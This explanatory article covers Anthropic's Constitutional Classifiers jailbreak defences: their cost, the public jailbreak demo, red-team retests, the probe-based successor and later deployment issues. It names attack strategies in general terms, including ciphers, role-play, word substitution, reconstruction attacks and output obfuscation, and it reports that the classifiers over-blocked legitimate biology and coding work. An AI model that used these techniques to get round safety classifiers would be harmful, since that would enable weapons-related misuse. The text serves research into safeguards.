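The team estimated the cost of each part of the system from Anthropic's per-token prices for developers, rather than measuring computing power directly, and we can reproduce the calculation. The average exchange in its sample from Claude's website had 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the guarded model, cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) gives prices of $0.80 and $4 from December 2024 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the basis for the classifiers.

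The input classifier reads the whole input and writes one token. The output classifier reads the answer and writes nothing. For an average exchange, this gives:

| Task | Cost in US cents | Share of the guarded model's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded model reads the input | 5.80 | 86.4% |
| Guarded model writes the answer | 0.91 | 13.6% |
| Input classifier | 1.55 | 23.1% |
| Output classifier | 0.05 | 0.7% |

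Together, the classifiers add 23.8% overhead, which matches the published 23.7% apart from rounding. About 97% of that overhead comes from reading the input a second time. The output classifier adds very little by comparison, even though it has to score every token as the answer appears.

The prototype's classifiers were as large as the model they guarded. Calculated the same way, they would have added roughly 89% to the cost of each exchange at Sonnet's prices. Nearly all of the improved system's saving therefore came from switching the classifiers to the smaller model.

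The estimate is based on prices, which reflect commercial decisions as well as computing costs. It also assumes that the classifiers' fixed instructions were already stored in memory and that the output classifier ran once on the finished answer. The overhead varies with use. Reading a token with the classifier costs 27% as much as reading it with the guarded model, but checking a written token costs about 5% as much as generating it with the guarded model. The overhead would be about 8% for a short exchange with 500 tokens in and 600 out, and would approach 27% for long input documents.

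Sharma and colleagues considered a 23.7% overhead and a 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals compatible with everyday deployment. A year later, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* said that the same overhead and refusals had "limited the deployment viability" of the system.

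## How researchers responded and what later tests found

### The public demo

On 3 February 2025, the day it announced the paper, Anthropic invited the public to try to jailbreak a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers for chemical weapons. The demo ran for a week and had eight levels, each with one forbidden question. A Claude model graded each answer by comparing it with one from an unguarded model to see if it had enough detail to pass. Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether these classifiers were the paper's improved system, but both covered chemical weapons.

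Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. The participant count includes only people who got past the first question.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. On 9 February, Jan Leike, one of the paper's authors, posted that someone had passed every level but that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak (The Decoder, 2025). Four days later, Anthropic confirmed that Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, working as a team, had found one. It judged Hunter Senft-Grupp's jailbreak borderline universal because some questions required substantial changes to the prompt and the last required feeding in parts of the answer. Valen Tagliabue, the first to pass all eight levels, and Andres Aldana used methods that did not count as universal. Anthropic had added prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on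 the third day and paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

The most successful strategies included ciphers, role-play and replacing dangerous words with harmless ones. Ciphers and word replacement exploit the first design's main weakness, which is that its output classifier checks the response without the prompt.

According to Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report, each winner needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. Their passing answers were fairly detailed. On seven of the eight questions, the average score of these answers was between 59% and 75% of a helpful-only model's average, and on the eighth it was slightly higher than the model's. Anthropic presents the missing detail as evidence that jailbreaks degrade a model's answers, but acknowledges that participants probably moved on as soon as they passed.

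### Was the demo easier than real misuse?

Anthropic gave two reasons why the demo was easier than real misuse. One was that the grader told participants almost at once whether an answer was good enough, while someone trying to build a weapon would have to test the instructions in practice. The safeguards report supports this, since participants needed at least 40 rounds of feedback to pass the sixth question, and even those who had passed seven needed at least three more hours for the eighth. A universal jailbreak in this sense still took work to adapt to each new question. However, feedback matters most while someone is developing an attack, and a skilled person could develop one on questions with known answers and pass it on.

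The other reason was that Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a live product it could watch for suspicious users and retrain the classifiers. It had tested retraining on about 16,000 prompts from the original bounty, using a language model to write variations on the earlier half of the attacks and training a new classifier on them. The success rate on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took under an hour and evaluating it took another one or two, though deployment could take days. The share of graduate-level biology questions wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

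This defence works only if Anthropic learns of the attack, and a malicious user has no reason to report it. Even with monitoring and bounties, Anthropic expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available for up to one day in every five to ten. Losing access on the other days would interrupt someone who needed months of help, but it would do less against someone who could collect most of the answers in a day. Anthropic considers the second case less likely but does not rule it out.

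### Outside reactions

Alex Robey, a jailbreak researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who took part in the original bounty, praised the scale of the tests and told MIT Technology Review that the method was "at the frontier of blocking harmful queries". He said the system he attacked often refused basic, harmless questions about biology and chemistry, which is consistent with the prototype's very high refusal rate. He recommended protecting models with several overlapping defences. SecurityInfoWatch republished the article as *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks* (2025).

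In the same article, Yuekang Li of the University of New South Wales predicted that users could "easily bypass" such filters by writing in cipher. Ciphers did help people get through in the demo a week later, but the hours the winners spent suggest that it was far from easy. Dennis Klinkhammer of FOM University of Applied Sciences in Cologne favoured using synthetic data because developers can produce it quickly as attacks change.

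The software developer Simon Willison (2025) objected on his blog to the focus on universal jailbreaks. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. He also pasted the demo's first question, about safety precautions for handling a nerve agent, into the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which answered it. Someone who passed that level had therefore beaten the filter but gained little information they couldn't get elsewhere.

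Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that someone stuck on one or two specific problems could gain a lot from a single conversation. The tests of the classifiers provide much less evidence about such people than about novices who need dozens of answers.

Some press coverage misdescribed the work. TechRadar's article *Anthropic has a new security system it says can stop almost all AI jailbreaks* reported an 81.6% reduction in successful jailbreaks. The success rate fell by 81.6 percentage points, from 86% to 4.4%, which is a reduction of about 95%. The article also described the classifiers as a way to give a language model human-like values, a description that fits Constitutional AI better.

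### Anthropic's retest of the two-classifier design

Anthropic's own researchers later found more weaknesses than the demo had revealed. For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built a new version of the two-classifier system, with an input classifier based on Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller output classifier. The system guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet and covered CBRN weapons. Red teamers again had eight questions, and the researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

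The red teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries. Four of these got the model to answer all eight questions at half detail, and participants estimated that these took an average of 27 hours of work. No single report in the original bounty had obtained answers to every question at that level. The retest shows that the two-classifier design could be beaten in less than a working week, but it doesn't show that the prototype would have failed too, because the retest used a different system and different questions.

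The researchers identified two families of attack. Reconstruction attacks scatter a harmful request through innocent material, such as computer code, and output obfuscation attacks get the model to disguise its answer. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that government testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks that similarly split harmful text into harmless-looking parts.

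These disguises can make the model much less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of the graduate-level questions in GPQA Diamond correctly. Its score fell to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues find the difference between the attacks worrying, because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model less.

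### How the successor works

The first remedy was an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt. It checks the prompt alone, then checks again every few tokens as the model generates its answer. If a user has told the model to call a dangerous chemical a food flavouring, the classifier can use that instruction when it judges the "recipe". The team didn't need a new training method because its existing input classifier already worked well in this role. The exchange classifier replaced both older classifiers but took about 50% more compute to run, because a larger model now had to process the answers.

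To reduce computation, the researchers put a smaller classifier, about a third of the size, in front of the larger one. It checked every exchange and passed roughly 10% to the larger classifier for a decision. Because it escalated suspicious exchanges instead of refusing them, its false alarms used extra computation but did not block users. This two-stage cascade used 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier alone, though much of that saving came from the updated second-stage classifier, which by itself used three times less.

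The final version replaces the cheap classifier with a linear probe, which uses the guarded model's activations, the internal numbers that the model computes anyway as it processes text. At each token t, the probe calculates

z(t) = W · a(t) + b

where a(t) is the list of activations from all the model's layers, and W and b are learned in training. A high z(t) indicates harm. The team estimates that a probe on a mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

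Training first averages the probe's score z over 16 neighbouring tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger a flag. It then weights the loss at each position in proportion to exp(z̄(t)), where z̄(t) is the averaged score. If an answer has averaged scores of −4, −4 and 3 at three positions, the last position gets 99.8% of the weight. If that answer is harmful, rating its harmless opening as safe adds almost nothing to the loss. If the answer is harmless, the single high score dominates the loss, and training pushes it down.

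When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination worked better than either part alone because the two tended to make different mistakes. The probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

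### How much better is it?

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared four systems:

| System | Cost relative to two-classifier system | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classifiers (retest) | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

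The compute overhead clearly fell by a large amount. Anthropic puts it at roughly 1% for the final system when it guards Claude Opus 4. The percentage would be higher for a model that uses less compute, because the second-stage classifier uses the same amount whichever model it guards.

The robustness figures are less certain because the counts are small. Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which did not elicit answers to all eight questions. At the old system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time, so the final system's result could be partly luck. Together, the three newer systems had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate. This is better evidence that judging both sides of an exchange helps. For the last two systems, the team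 also gave red teamers sample questions with their rubrics and paid extra for more detailed answers, which should have made the test harder for the systems to withstand.

Anthropic advertised the final system's refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers. That compares the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals that the 2025 paper measured in 5,000 conversations with a chemical-weapons filter. In the retest, the two-classifier system refused 0.073% of production traffic, and the drop from that rate is about 32%. The final system refused more than the two intermediate versions. The 0.05% figure comes from a month in which the final system scored live traffic in the background without blocking anything.

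A bounty also shows only what its participants can do. The cascade's red teamers found no jailbreak that got answers to every question as detailed as an unguarded model's, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* notes that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a lot of effort. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported an automated universal jailbreak of Anthropic's classifiers, though experts had needed months to develop it. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report that the institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources.

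### In production since May 2025

Constitutional Classifiers went into production with Claude Opus 4 as the real-time layer of the ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic had planned in 2024. The company exempted some vetted users from the classifiers and offered up to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks. On 22 May, Anthropic moved participants from an earlier bounty to a new one on the classifiers, according to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025).

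Before the release, Anthropic tested the production classifiers on attacks that had drawn detailed answers in its earlier bounty. The production classifiers blocked 98.3% of these attacks, and the older system that had withstood thousands of hours of red teaming blocked 93.1%. The comparison favours the newer classifiers because people had designed the attacks against an early version.

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that from May 2025 until April 2026, its biological-weapons classifiers had not covered the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) that about 50,000 people had access, and that a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic later had a model search the conversations. Staff read 62 flagged transcripts that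 came from neither its own teams nor deliberate red teaming, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Mowshowitz now suspects that anyone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may simply have avoided them.

### The filters on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with separate filters for biology and cybersecurity. The biology filter follows the constitutional method. At launch it diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model, which was closer to the prototype's high refusal rate than to the 0.05% rate of the previous winter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company then rewrote the constitution to spell out more permitted harmless uses, generated new training data from it and retrained the classifier. In tests, this cut diverted biology requests by about 85%. The filter still diverts professional work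 in areas such as virology and toxicology.

The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 three days after its release, having learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's cybersecurity safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone and restored it on 1 July. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It also says that a new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding work more often. Anthropic calls its biology and cybersecurity classifiers similar, but it does not describe the cybersecurity ones as trained from a constitution.

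Whether Fable 5 had been jailbroken depended on the definition. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that users had bypassed the model's cybersecurity restriction. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have obtained information on several dangerous subjects, but Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. Anthropic also said that thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak. During the suspension, Willison wondered whether the company had ever dealt with the computer-generated attack strings that researchers published in 2023.

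Anthropic has since moved some way towards Willison's earlier objection. In July 2026, it published an early draft of a five-level severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks and asked for feedback. Breadth is one of four criteria, alongside how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A narrow jailbreak can receive a high rating if a single output is dangerous enough.
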